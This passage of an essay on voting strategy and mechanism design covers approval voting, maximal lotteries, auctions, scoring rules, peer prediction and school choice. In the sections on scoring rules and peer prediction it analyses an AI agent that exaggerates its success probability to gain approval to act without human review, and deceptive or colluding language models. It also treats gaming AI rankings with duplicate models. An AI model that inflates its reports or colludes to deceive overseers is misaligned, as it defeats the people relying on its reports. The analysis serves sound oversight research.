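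Her best response is then to approve of every candidate she prefers to the expected leader, and to approve of the leader only if she prefers the leader to the expected runner-up. This rule gets its name from *The Leader Rule* (Laslier, 2009), the published version of the paper. A voter who follows it never approves of one candidate while withholding approval from another she likes better, so she doesn't need to misstate the order of her preferences.

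The rule leads Quinn's electorate away from the bad equilibrium. Suppose the first poll shows A ahead and C second, as in the plurality contest.

| What voters expect | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads, C is second | 51 | 85 | 49 |
| B leads, A is second | 15 | 85 | 25 |
| B leads, C is second | 15 | 75 | 25 |

At the first step, the 36 approve of B while still approving of A, so supporting B does not weaken their vote against C. B takes the lead. After two more rounds, the votes match what voters expected, and the process stops.

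Laslier proved that this must happen in any equilibrium without ties. Every candidate except the leader gets votes from exactly the people who prefer that candidate to the leader. The leader can stay ahead only if each of these groups is a minority, which makes the leader a Condorcet winner. If there is a Condorcet winner with a single closest rival, the equilibrium is also unique.

The theorem assumes that voters care only about who wins, share accurate expectations about the candidates' order, and are never indifferent between two candidates. The last assumption matters when two similar candidates face a common opponent. Suppose 35 voters value A at 9 and B at 8, 25 value A at 8 and B at 9, and all 60 value C at 0. The remaining 40 like only C and are indifferent between A and B. If the first two groups approve of both A and B, those candidates tie at 60. Each group can then gain by withdrawing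 approval from its second choice, but if more than 20 voters in each group do so, C wins with 40.

Laslier's rule gives two equilibria in this case, one electing A and the other B. In each, one group supports the other's favourite, but the other group doesn't return the support. If the 40 had even a slight preference for A over B, only the equilibrium that elects A would remain. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) notes that the problem of a divided majority facing a united minority goes back at least to Borda in 1781.

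The independence of the recording errors matters too. Laslier acknowledges that if the uncertainty came from turnout, errors in different candidates' totals would be correlated. In *Condorcet consistency of approval voting*, Núñez studied a model with a random number of voters and found an equilibrium where a candidate loses despite being the first choice of more than half the electorate.

Durand and colleagues studied how common such cases are. They proved that with three candidates and a random number of voters, any Condorcet winner wins in at least one approval equilibrium. They then generated 10,000 sets of preferences at random and computed every equilibrium that does not depend on how strong voters' preferences are. Only 0.1 per cent of the sets with a Condorcet winner had an equilibrium of this kind that elected someone else.

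They also simulated election campaigns. Each began with a random poll. Some voters then adjusted their ballots in response to the current and earlier polls, and the process repeated. When there was a Condorcet winner, that candidate won 99.96 per cent of the time under approval voting and 66.1 per cent under plurality. The plurality figure is close to two thirds because the first poll fixes which two candidates voters regard as serious, and a random poll leaves the Condorcet winner out of that pair one time in three. Real early polls presumably reflect preferences to some extent, so plurality should do better in practice. Approval voting kept its advantage when half the simulated voters ignored the polls and voted for their favourite.

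When there is no Condorcet winner, approval voting usually doesn't converge. Whichever candidate leads, more than half the voters prefer a particular rival and approve of that rival instead. In the simulations, only 19.3 per cent of such campaigns converged.

*Classical electoral competition under approval voting* extends the analysis by letting parties choose their policies. If voters follow the leader rule and one policy would beat all others, an equilibrium supports that policy. If policies also lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, that equilibrium is unique.

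### How many voters act strategically

These results matter only to the extent that voters behave strategically. This is hard to measure because nobody records voters' true preferences, and a strategic voter whose favourite is in a close race casts the same ballot as an honest one.

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, distinguish voting strategically from voting for someone other than one's favourite. They fit a model of strategic voting to data from Japanese general elections, and report ranges because the model allows several outcomes for the same preferences. They estimate that 63.4 to 84.9 per cent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of those strategic voters, or roughly 1 to 4 per cent of the electorate, voted for someone other than their favourite. They argue that earlier studies measured only this smaller group and called it strategic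 voting.

An estimate from Germany looks far higher, but it covers only voters whose favourite candidate is out of contention. Germans cast one vote for a local candidate, under plurality, and another for a party list. In *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, Spenkuch used the different incentives of the two votes and found that about 35 per cent of voters with a hopeless favourite abandon that candidate. Most voters' favourites are in contention. If one voter in ten had a hopeless favourite, and 35 per cent of those voters switched, 3.5 per cent of all ballots would go to a second choice, which is within the Japanese range.

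The German figure also means that about two thirds of the people with a reason to switch did not. *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) later used German data to test the strategic model against one in which people get satisfaction from supporting their favourite. Neither model explained the main features of the data, and voters did not divide neatly into strategic and sincere types. This casts doubt on the assumption, made in simulations such as those of Durand and colleagues, that a fixed share of the electorate is strategic and the rest never are.

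British evidence suggests that expectations matter much as Myerson and Weber assumed. Election Analysis' *Tactical voting* cites polling in which 19 per cent of voters intended to vote mainly to keep another party out, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than ballots. *The most disproportionate UK election*, on the 2024 general election, finds more tactical voting between Labour and the Liberal Democrats where people saw the local race as competitive. Fisher (2026), in *Tactical voting at the local and devolved elections 2026*, found little sign of it two years later. Tactical voting gets harder as support spreads over more parties, because voters can no longer easily tell which two are in contention. Fieldhouse and Fisher (2026), in *From Strategic Voters to Strategic Options*, add that a voter in such a contest may have several strategic options, which studies of three-party races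 overlook.

Strategic voting can therefore be common without producing the coordinated result of an equilibrium. If a third of the 36 B supporters in Quinn's example still voted for B and everyone else voted as in the A-versus-C equilibrium, A would get 39 votes and C would win with 49, despite having the lowest total value of the three.

### A lottery as the equilibrium of a game between candidates

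In a Condorcet cycle, each candidate would lose a head-to-head vote to another. One solution is to define a game in which the candidates, rather than the voters, are the moves. Suppose that of 60 voters, 15 rank the candidates A, B, C; 20 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 20 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 30.

Two imaginary players each name a candidate, and the one whose candidate wins head to head scores the margin of victory. If one player always names the same candidate, the other can name one that beats it, as in rock, paper, scissors, so in equilibrium both players randomise. The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 that society draw the winner using these equilibrium probabilities, and the mathematician Peter Fishburn later studied the method under the name maximal lotteries.

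Here the probabilities are 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C. To check them, set each candidate in turn against a draw from this lottery:

- A loses 30 to C a third of the time and gains 20 from B half the time, so its average margin is −10 + 10 = 0.
- B loses 20 to A a sixth of the time and gains 10 from C a third of the time, which again gives 0.
- C loses 10 to B half the time and gains 30 from A a sixth of the time, and its average is also 0.

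No candidate beats this lottery on average, so no other lottery does either. When three candidates form a cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks that candidate, which is B in Quinn's example.

Maximal lotteries remove one important kind of gaming, entering a similar candidate to help an existing one win. Suppose B's backers enter a second candidate, B′, whom every voter ranks just below B. Under the Borda count, C wins without B′, with 70 points to 55 each for A and B. With B′, the points for each rank become 3, 2, 1 and 0, and B wins with 115 points to 95 each for A and C. Each voter places B′ between B and the candidates they like less, which adds a point to B's lead over those candidates.

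In the lottery, B′ has probability 0 and nothing else changes. If B′ were an exact copy, tied with B head to head, the two would share B's probability of 1/2 in some way, but A would still have 1/6 and C 1/3. Entering more copies doesn't help either. A copy has the same margins against A and C as the original, so it gives neither player in the game a new way to win.

But voters can still gain by lying. Suppose one of the 25 voters who rank the candidates C, A, B puts A first and C second. C's margin over A falls from 30 to 28, and the probabilities become 5/29 for A, 14/29 for B and 10/29 for C. The chance of C, her favourite, rises from 33.3 to 34.5 per cent, and the chance of B, whom she likes least, falls from 50 to 48.3 per cent. If ten of the 25 do the same, C's chance rises to one half and B's falls to a quarter. They help C by making C look weaker against A, because the equilibrium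 then gives less probability to B, the candidate who beats C. The equilibrium is between candidates and takes the ballots as given, so it does not make honesty a voter's best response.

The method also ignores how much voters care. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed a richer version in October 2022, in one of the essays listed in LessWrong's *Voting Theory*. The players name lotteries over candidates, voters compare those lotteries by expected value, and the equilibrium is a lottery over lotteries. This version allows voters to strike bargains. Suppose three equal groups each value only their own favourite. A lottery that gives each favourite a third loses to one that gives two of them a half each, since two of the three groups gain. That lottery loses to one that gives 60 per cent to one of its two winners and 40 per cent to the excluded group's favourite. Every lottery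 loses to some other lottery, so the solution has to randomise among them.

It isn't obvious that such an equilibrium always exists, because the players have infinitely many lotteries to choose from and a tiny change can reverse a group's preference. In May 2024 the LessWrong contributor Lorxus argued that geometrically maximal lottery-lotteries exist, and a week later argued that they are probably not unique.

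### Training and ranking AI systems

The game between candidates applies directly to training on human comparisons. Suppose the 60 voters are labellers and A, B and C are three styles of answer. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number, so it cannot represent a cycle. If every labeller compares every pair once, C wins 70 of its 120 comparisons, while A and B win 55 each, so C gets the highest score. Training then pushes the system towards C, although 35 of the 60 labellers prefer B to C.

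Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They train a model to estimate how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer a score. They then look for a system whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any competing system. In this example, that system would give answers in styles A, B and C with the probabilities of the maximal lottery. In practice, the training penalises the system for moving far from its starting point, so the result only approximates the lottery.

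Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025) made the connection to voting theory explicit in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They reported experiments in which methods of this family respected majority preferences and handled cycles more reliably than standard RLHF. That result applies to honest comparisons, but a labeller can gain by misstating her ranking, just as the voter did by moving C to second place. When each query has only two possible answers, a maximal lottery reduces to majority rule, one of the strategyproof rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied in 2026. With three or more answers, it is no longer strategyproof.

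Public rankings of AI models have a similar problem with copies. Many of them ask users to compare answers from two models and compute ratings from the wins and losses, much as chess federations rate players. If the three candidates were models and each pair met equally often, C would lead such a ranking. The developer of B could take first place by entering B′, a slightly worse version of the same model, because B would collect wins against it, as it does under the Borda count. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu et al., 2025) found that such ratings are sensitive to redundant entries in this way. It proposed treating the evaluation as a three-player game and rating the models by its equilibrium, so that redundant entries do not distort the ratings.

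Equilibrium ratings have their own weakness, because noise in the data can change them sharply. If four of the 20 labellers who rank the options B, C, A change to C, B, A, then B's margin over C shrinks from 10 to 2, and C's probability rises only from 33 to 38 per cent. If six of them change, C beats both rivals and its probability rises to 100 per cent. The two cases differ by only two labellers out of 60. A developer who can't manipulate the ranking with copies may therefore still gain a great deal from a few false comparisons in a close contest.

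## Mechanisms that make honesty the best response

A voter faces no penalty for casting a false ballot, which is part of why so few voting rules are strategyproof. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that builds rules for people with private information, often has more ways to encourage honesty. The designer may be able to charge money, pay for accurate forecasts, or exploit the fact that each person cares only about her own share of the result. Any of these can make lying no better for a person than telling the truth.

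### The revelation principle

Suppose two people submit sealed bids for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays her bid. Each knows what the painting is worth to her, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Bidding one's full value is pointless, because a winner who does so gains nothing. In equilibrium, each bids half. If the rival does this, a bid of b (up to 50) wins with probability 2b/100, and the expected gain of a bidder with value v,

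(v − b) × 2b/100,

is largest at b = v/2. Bidders with values of 80 and 60 therefore bid 40 and 30, and the first gets the painting for 40.

The auctioneer can do the halving instead. Bidders report their values, and the one with the higher report wins and pays half of what she reported. Reporting 80 now has the same effect as bidding 40 did before, so a bidder who wanted to bid 40 now wants to report 80, which is her true value. If the other bidder reports honestly, a bidder does best by reporting honestly too, and the first bidder still gets the painting for 40.

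By the revelation principle, any outcome that a rule produces in equilibrium, however much gaming is involved, can also be produced by a rule under which honesty is an equilibrium. In the original equilibrium, each agent has a plan that turns her private information into a message. The designer writes a new rule that takes the information itself as input, applies each agent's plan to her report, and feeds the resulting messages into the old rule. Honest reports therefore lead to the same outcome as before. If an agent could gain from a false report while the others were honest, she could also have gained under the old rule by sending the message that this report produces, so the original plans would not have been an equilibrium. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) uses the same argument for a designer who can check some reports at a cost.

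The principle saves designers work because if no rule with an honest equilibrium reaches a goal, no rule reaches it in any equilibrium. But it doesn't improve the result. The seller of the painting still gets 40, and a rule with a bad equilibrium becomes an honest rule with an equally bad outcome. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that the principle concerns private information, not whether the designer can observe an agent's actions. A school district that asks its contractor for an honest report still can't see whether the contractor taught the children or drilled them.

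The designer also has to know the equilibrium to build it into the rule. With three bidders, each bids two thirds of her value. If the auctioneer kept halving the reported values, all three would overstate their values by a third. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) finds that a naive use of the principle fails when the designer doesn't know the odds that the agents face.

In an example from Whitmeyer (2026), *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, a principal wants a decision to match a state that one agent privately knows, but that agent wants the same decision in every state, so her reports are useless. A second agent has the same aims as the principal and knows which state is more likely, so letting the second agent decide works well. A rule that asks agents only for private information about themselves can't do as well, because the second agent has none to report.

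Whitmeyer's main result is about rules with several equilibria. Suppose two agents each want to do what the other does, so it is an equilibrium for both to tell the truth and also for both to lie. The principal may be able to remove the bad equilibrium by adding a third message that is always better than lying, but worse than honesty once nobody lies. Simplifying the rule to ask only for honest reports removes that message, and the bad equilibrium returns. Whitmeyer proves that simplifying in this way is harmless in every setting only if the principal assumes that her favourite equilibrium will occur. That assumption is the fourth premise of the argument for equilibrium reasoning, that agents settle on the equilibrium the designer expects.

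A designer who can set any payments can make honesty the only equilibrium and still get almost the same result, if the agents' information is independent, each agent's payoff depends on her own information and not on the others', and money simply adds to everyone's payoff.

### Second-price auctions

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, however others are likely to bid. The table shows what a bidder who values a painting at 80 gains from three possible bids.

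| Highest rival bid | She bids 60 | She bids 80 | She bids 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding less than the painting is worth to her can only lose her a painting she would have been glad to buy, and bidding more can only win it at a price above its value to her. In terms of the menus used to analyse voting, her options are nothing or the painting at a price set only by the other bids, and bidding honestly always gets her the option she prefers.

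In a first-price auction, the bid is a proxy for value, and every bidder games it by bidding below their value. The two bidders above both bid half their values, so the one who values the painting more still wins. The seller receives 33⅓ on average in either auction, although with values of 80 and 60 the first-price auction brings in 40 and the second-price auction 60.

The first-price result depends on each bidder correctly guessing how the others will bid, which bidders don't need to do in a second-price auction. If the bidder with a value of 60 expects tougher competition and bids 45, he beats the bid of 40 and wins the painting, even though the other bidder values it more.

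However, bidders have to trust the seller. A seller who sees bids of 80 and 60 can invent a bid of 79 and collect 79 instead of 60. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse this temptation in a broader class of sealed-bid markets. The operator gains by inflating a losing bid, and the winner can't distinguish an inflated bid from a real one. A public ascending auction removes the opportunity because everyone sees the price rise, but the bids are no longer private. The sealed-bid auction is strategyproof for bidders, but it still depends on the third premise, that the designer can commit.

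### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended Vickrey's idea to almost any joint decision. The designer picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss she causes the others:

the others' total if she were absent − the others' total under the chosen option.

In the painting auction, the winner pays 60 because she deprives the second bidder of something worth 60. Honesty is a dominant strategy because a person's own value minus this payment equals the total value to everyone minus an amount she can't affect. She therefore wants the designer to maximise the true total, and an honest report leads the designer to do so.

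Suppose a town can build a footbridge for 100, and three households value it at 50, 40 and 30. The total is 120, so the town builds it. Without the first household, the total would be only 70, and the town would not build. The first household therefore pays 30, the difference between the cost and the bridge's value to the others. By the same calculation, the second household pays 20 and the third pays 10. The first household could avoid paying by claiming a value below 30, but then the town would not build, and the household would lose a bridge it values at 50.

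The payments add up to 60, which leaves the town 40 short. The mechanism also deters lying only when households act alone. If the first two households agree to claim 100 each, no single household changes the decision, so nobody pays and the town bears the whole cost.

Deficits are hard to avoid. Suppose a seller values a used car at 50 and a buyer values it at 70, and neither knows the other's figure. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the buyer pays 50 and the seller receives 70, so someone else has to supply the other 20. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if it is uncertain whether the buyer values the car more than the seller does, no rule can keep participation voluntary, do without outside money and guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the car more. By the revelation principle, they only had to rule out mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium.

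The loss can be moderate. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best rule without a subsidy produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. It captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Consistent with the modest claim, the traders' responses don't undo such a rule, but no rule without a subsidy can produce every worthwhile trade.

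### Proper scoring rules

Paying forecasters for accuracy can also encourage dishonesty if the payment formula is wrong. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r of rain, and her penalty is the distance between r and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for none. If she believes the chance is 0.7 and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting a probability of 1 lowers it to 0.3, so she does better by exaggerating.

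The quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares the distance. For a forecaster whose true belief is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report has no effect on the last term, and the squared term is zero only when r = p, so she does best by reporting her belief. At p = 0.7, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting certainty. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. The logarithmic score, which equals the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper.

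A proper score makes honesty the best response without any assumption about other people, but only if there is an outcome to score against and the forecaster cares about nothing except the score. It doesn't make the forecaster well informed, since someone who never looks at the sky can honestly report the long-run average. It does reward knowledge to some extent, because the expected penalty falls from 0.25 for a belief of 0.5 to 0.09 for a belief of 0.9.

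### When the principal acts on the forecast

That last condition fails when the forecast decides something the forecaster cares about. In the main case that Lovén and Tarkoma study, an AI agent wants permission to act without human review. It knows the probability p that the action will succeed and reports r. With a quadratic score, the agent chooses r to maximise

γq(r) − β(r − p)²,

where q(r) is the chance of approval after a report of r, γ is the value of approval to the agent, and β is the weight it puts on accuracy. The principal commits to q in advance and wants to approve exactly those actions whose chance of success is above a break-even level.

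The penalty is squared, so it is almost zero for a small exaggeration. If the chance of approval is rising at the agent's true level, a small enough exaggeration gains the agent more than the penalty takes away, so honesty is not a best response. If the chance of approval rises linearly with the report, every agent exaggerates by the same amount, except near the ends of the scale, and the principal can subtract it. However, the principal can't use a linear rule to approve everyone above the break-even level and nobody below it.

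Lovén and Tarkoma credit Boutilier with showing earlier that basing a decision on a scored report can give the reporter a reason to lie. They add that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the principal's best approval rule always does this, so the principal's attempt to use the reports well makes them inaccurate.

The solution is to set the bar above the break-even probability, at a level called the reserve. Suppose the break-even probability is 0.4 and γ/β is 0.09. An agent will then exaggerate by up to 0.3, the square root of 0.09. If the bar is at 0.4, every agent with a true probability above 0.1 gets approval. If it is at 0.7, only agents with a true probability above 0.4 do.

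| True probability | Penalty for reporting 0.7, in units of β | Report | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.10 | no |
| 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.35 | no |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.70 | yes |
| 0.80 | not needed | 0.80 | yes |

The principal makes the same decisions as it would if it could see the true probabilities, and the right threshold doesn't depend on how common good and bad actions are. Approval can rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.7, rather than jumping from 0 to 1. A gentler slope causes some mistakes, but the loss is proportional to the cube of the shortfall in steepness, so a small shortfall hardly matters.

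Here the strong claim holds even though the reports are false. But every agent whose belief is between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7, so a clinician or insurer who relied on the number would be misled and couldn't recover the original belief. By the revelation principle, there is also a rule that leads to the same decisions and makes honesty the best response. This rule charges the agent γ whenever the agent is approved, which cancels the prize. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that the charge makes reports honest without improving decisions, and that an AI agent with no budget and a reward fixed by its training can't pay it.

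The principal has to know γ/β, which depends on the agent's training. If the ratio is really 0.16, the agent will exaggerate by up to 0.4, and a bar at 0.7 lets in every action above 0.3. If the ratio exceeds 0.36, even a bar at 1 lets in some bad actions. The principal can then keep them out by approving reports of 1 only some of the time, for instance half the time if the ratio is 0.72. In the model, the score applies whether or not the principal approves, which seems to require some way of learning how a refused action would have turned out. The model covers a single decision and leaves out what an agent might do to protect its reputation.

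### Peer prediction

Many questions, such as whether an essay is well argued, have no outcome to score answers against. For these questions, peer prediction pays people according to how well their answers help predict other people's answers.

Suppose a film is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of two reviewers independently judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the first reviewer thinks the film is good, the chance that the second does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A forecaster predicting whether the second reviewer will say "good" starts at 0.5, and should move to 0.68 if the first says "good" and to 0.32 if she says "bad". The first reviewer is paid by how much her answer reduces the forecaster's expected quadratic penalty. If both reviewers are honest, the penalty falls from 0.25 to about 0.218, so she earns 0.032. If she lies while the other is honest, it rises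 to 0.347 and she loses 0.097. Honesty is therefore her best response when the other reviewer is honest, even though nobody ever learns whether the film was good.

But suppose both reviewers say "good" about every film. The forecaster still moves to 0.68, and because the other reviewer is certain to say "good", the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.102. Each reviewer now earns 0.148, more than four times what honesty pays, and would lose money by saying anything else. This is therefore an equilibrium that the reviewers have good reason to prefer to honesty, even though their answers contain no information.

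The bonus disappears if the forecaster knows the reviewers' strategy. When both reviewers always say "good", the forecaster expects that before hearing either answer, so the answers don't improve its forecast and the payment is zero. Always saying "good" is still an equilibrium, because neither reviewer can gain by changing alone, but honesty now pays more. However, if both reviewers always say the opposite of what they think, and the forecaster knows it, they earn as much as if they were honest.

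Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied a method of this kind to language models. One model's answer serves as a clue, and a separate "expert" model estimates how likely another model's answer is with and without the clue. The score is the increase in log probability. They restate a known theorem that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score, provided all the models have the same prior beliefs. They also prove that honesty remains approximately a best response when beliefs differ, if the pool of models is large and varied enough.

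In one training experiment, researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model recovered less.

They also used the scores to tell honest models from models instructed to deceive. Judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the clue, so a misleading clue harms its prediction more and receives a lower score. The models in these tests had not been trained on the scores, so the equilibrium theorem doesn't explain the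 result.

Peer prediction did worse with a larger expert. Across answers from several models, the correlation between its scores and correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. At 7 billion parameters, a direct judge reached a correlation of 0.24.

Coordinated deception also remains a danger. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. Results were better with a much smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The theorem covers only one participant deviating at a time, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

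Qiu and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, which they hid from the scoring and used only to check it. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore worked best in subjects where answers are comparatively easy to check, and the evidence for using it on questions that nobody can check is weaker.

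### School places in Boston

Boston used to assign school places by a rule that rewarded tactical rankings. Each family ranked up to five schools. The district first considered only first choices, using priorities such as having a sibling at the school or living nearby, and a lottery to break ties. It then filled the remaining places from second choices, and so on.

Suppose three schools have one place each. Dana and Eli both rank North first and South second, and Faye ranks South first. Eli has priority at North and Dana has priority at South. Under the old rule, Eli gets North and Faye gets South in the first round. Dana gets East, despite her priority at South. She would have got South if she had ranked it first.

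Boston families knew that ranking schools strategically could help them. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) cites the district's own guide, which advised parents to "consider choosing less popular schools" for a better chance of their first choice. One parents' group recommended choosing a popular school first and a safe one second. The Lyndon school had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first. Only 45 ranked it second, a choice that was certain to fail because first choices would fill the school.

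Not everyone understood the rule so well. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, which wasted the second choice. Of these, 782 ended up with no assigned school, and 63 of them would have got a school on their list if they had left out their second choice. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on the harm from that mistake.

The gaming also made the share of students who got their stated first choice a misleading measure of success. That share was between 77 and 86 per cent, but it included students whose families had given up on their favourite school and listed a safe one first.

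In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to replace the rule with deferred acceptance. Students apply to their first choices, and each school tentatively holds the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school can drop a student it was holding for a new applicant with higher priority. In the example, North rejects Dana, who then applies to South and displaces Faye, and Faye goes to East. Dana loses nothing by ranking North first, and no student can gain by submitting a false list. The theorem about voting does not apply here because each student cares only about her own place.

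When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues ran the existing lists for elementary schools through both rules, 77.9 per cent of students got their stated first choice under the old rule and 73.7 per cent under deferred acceptance. By that measure, the change looked slightly harmful. The superintendent argued that it was fairer because a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who strategise badly or not at all.

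Deferred acceptance can assign two students to schools they would both prefer to swap. Top trading cycles, another strategyproof mechanism, prevents this by letting students trade their priorities. The superintendent rejected it partly because he thought some priorities, such as those for siblings, should not be traded.

The reform may have left some families worse off. *Leveling the Playing Field* models the old rule with some families who rank honestly and others who play best responses. The honest families in effect lose priority to the strategic ones, who do at least as well in the old rule's best equilibrium as under deferred acceptance. However, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, find that in large random markets where many students have equal priority, many honest students prefer the old rule and many prefer deferred acceptance, and the same is true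 of strategic students.

In their study of New York City's high-school match, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth found that when a lottery decides between students with equal priority, some may end up in schools they would gladly swap with each other. The city can't remove this inefficiency without weakening students' incentive to rank schools honestly.

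## Paying for measured performance when part of the work is unmeasured

Auctions and school matching depend on information that people hold privately. Employers also have to influence what people do. A job usually has several parts, and the employer can measure only some of them. Asking the worker to report honestly on the rest helps little if her pay depends on what she says.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the model that economists generally use for this problem. Earlier theory had treated performance pay as a compromise between effort and risk. A larger bonus makes people work harder, but they want extra pay because their income depends more on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that a bonus also affects how people divide their attention among tasks. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents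 argued that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing in order to drill basic skills. They concluded that a fixed salary would be better than a bonus based on so narrow a measure, which can be true in the model.

### A bonus for one task out of two

Suppose a test measures basic skills but not higher-order thinking, and teachers give some time to both even without a bonus. The school pays a fixed salary plus α for each point of measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best rate is

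α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the teacher's cost of extra effort on each task rises as she does more of that task, and C₁₂ measures how fast it rises as she does more of the other. σ² is the variance of the noise in the test, and r is the teacher's risk aversion.

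When a bonus draws one more unit of effort into teaching basic skills, the teacher withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ units from teaching thinking skills. The numerator of the formula is therefore the school's net gain from that unit. Suppose the teacher doesn't mind risk, and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If neither task affects the cost of the other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best rate is 1. If the tasks compete for the same hours and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5.

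If the tasks compete and thinking is worth 3 to the school, the formula gives a rate of −0.5, so the school should penalise high scores. But teachers could escape the penalty by telling pupils to leave answers blank, so the best workable rate is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

### How much a distorted measure can recover

In the teaching example, one task has no effect on the measure. Other measures respond to everything a worker does, but in the wrong proportions. The economist George Baker analysed distorted measures in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). He later described performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk, in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). The loss from distortion is easiest to see if risk is left out.

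Let e be the list of a worker's efforts, f the value of one unit of each, and g the effect of one unit of each on the measure. The true value of the work is f·e, which means each effort times its value, added up. Measured performance is g·e. Effort costs the worker ½|e|², half the sum of the squared efforts, and her pay is a fixed salary plus b times the measure. She therefore maximises

b(g·e) − ½|e|².

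Slightly increasing any effort raises her pay, per unit of effort, by b times that effort's entry in g. The marginal cost equals the amount of that effort she already supplies, so she chooses e = bg. Raising b increases all her efforts by the same proportion.

The surplus is the true value minus the cost of effort,

b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²,

and the fixed salary only determines how the two sides divide it. It is largest when b = f·g/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the employer could pay for true value directly, the worker would choose e = f, and the surplus would be ½|f|². The best bonus therefore recovers a share of the first best equal to

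(f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²),

which is the squared cosine of the angle between f and g.

Suppose a call centre values both quickness and care in its staff, and one unit of either is worth 1 to it, so f = (1, 1). It pays a bonus based on the number of calls completed. A unit of quickness adds 1 to that number, but a unit of care subtracts 0.5 because careful calls last longer, so g = (1, −0.5). Zero stands for what staff do without a bonus, and negative care means working to get callers off the line.

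| Bonus rate | Quickness | Care | Measured performance | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| First best | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A rate of 1 pays for quickness at exactly its true value but produces a loss of 0.125, and any rate above 0.8 is worse than no bonus. A manager who works out the staff's response in advance chooses 0.4 and gets a surplus of 0.1. This supports the modest claim, because staff do hurry callers and the manager has already allowed for it. The strong claim fails because even 0.4, the best rate, yields only a tenth of the achievable surplus.

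The manager can't see this in the figures, because measured performance is 0.5 under both the best bonus and ideal effort, even though ideal effort produces ten times the surplus. Cutting the rate from 1 to 0.4 reduces measured performance by 60 per cent, so a manager whose superiors watch the call count would find the cut hard to defend.

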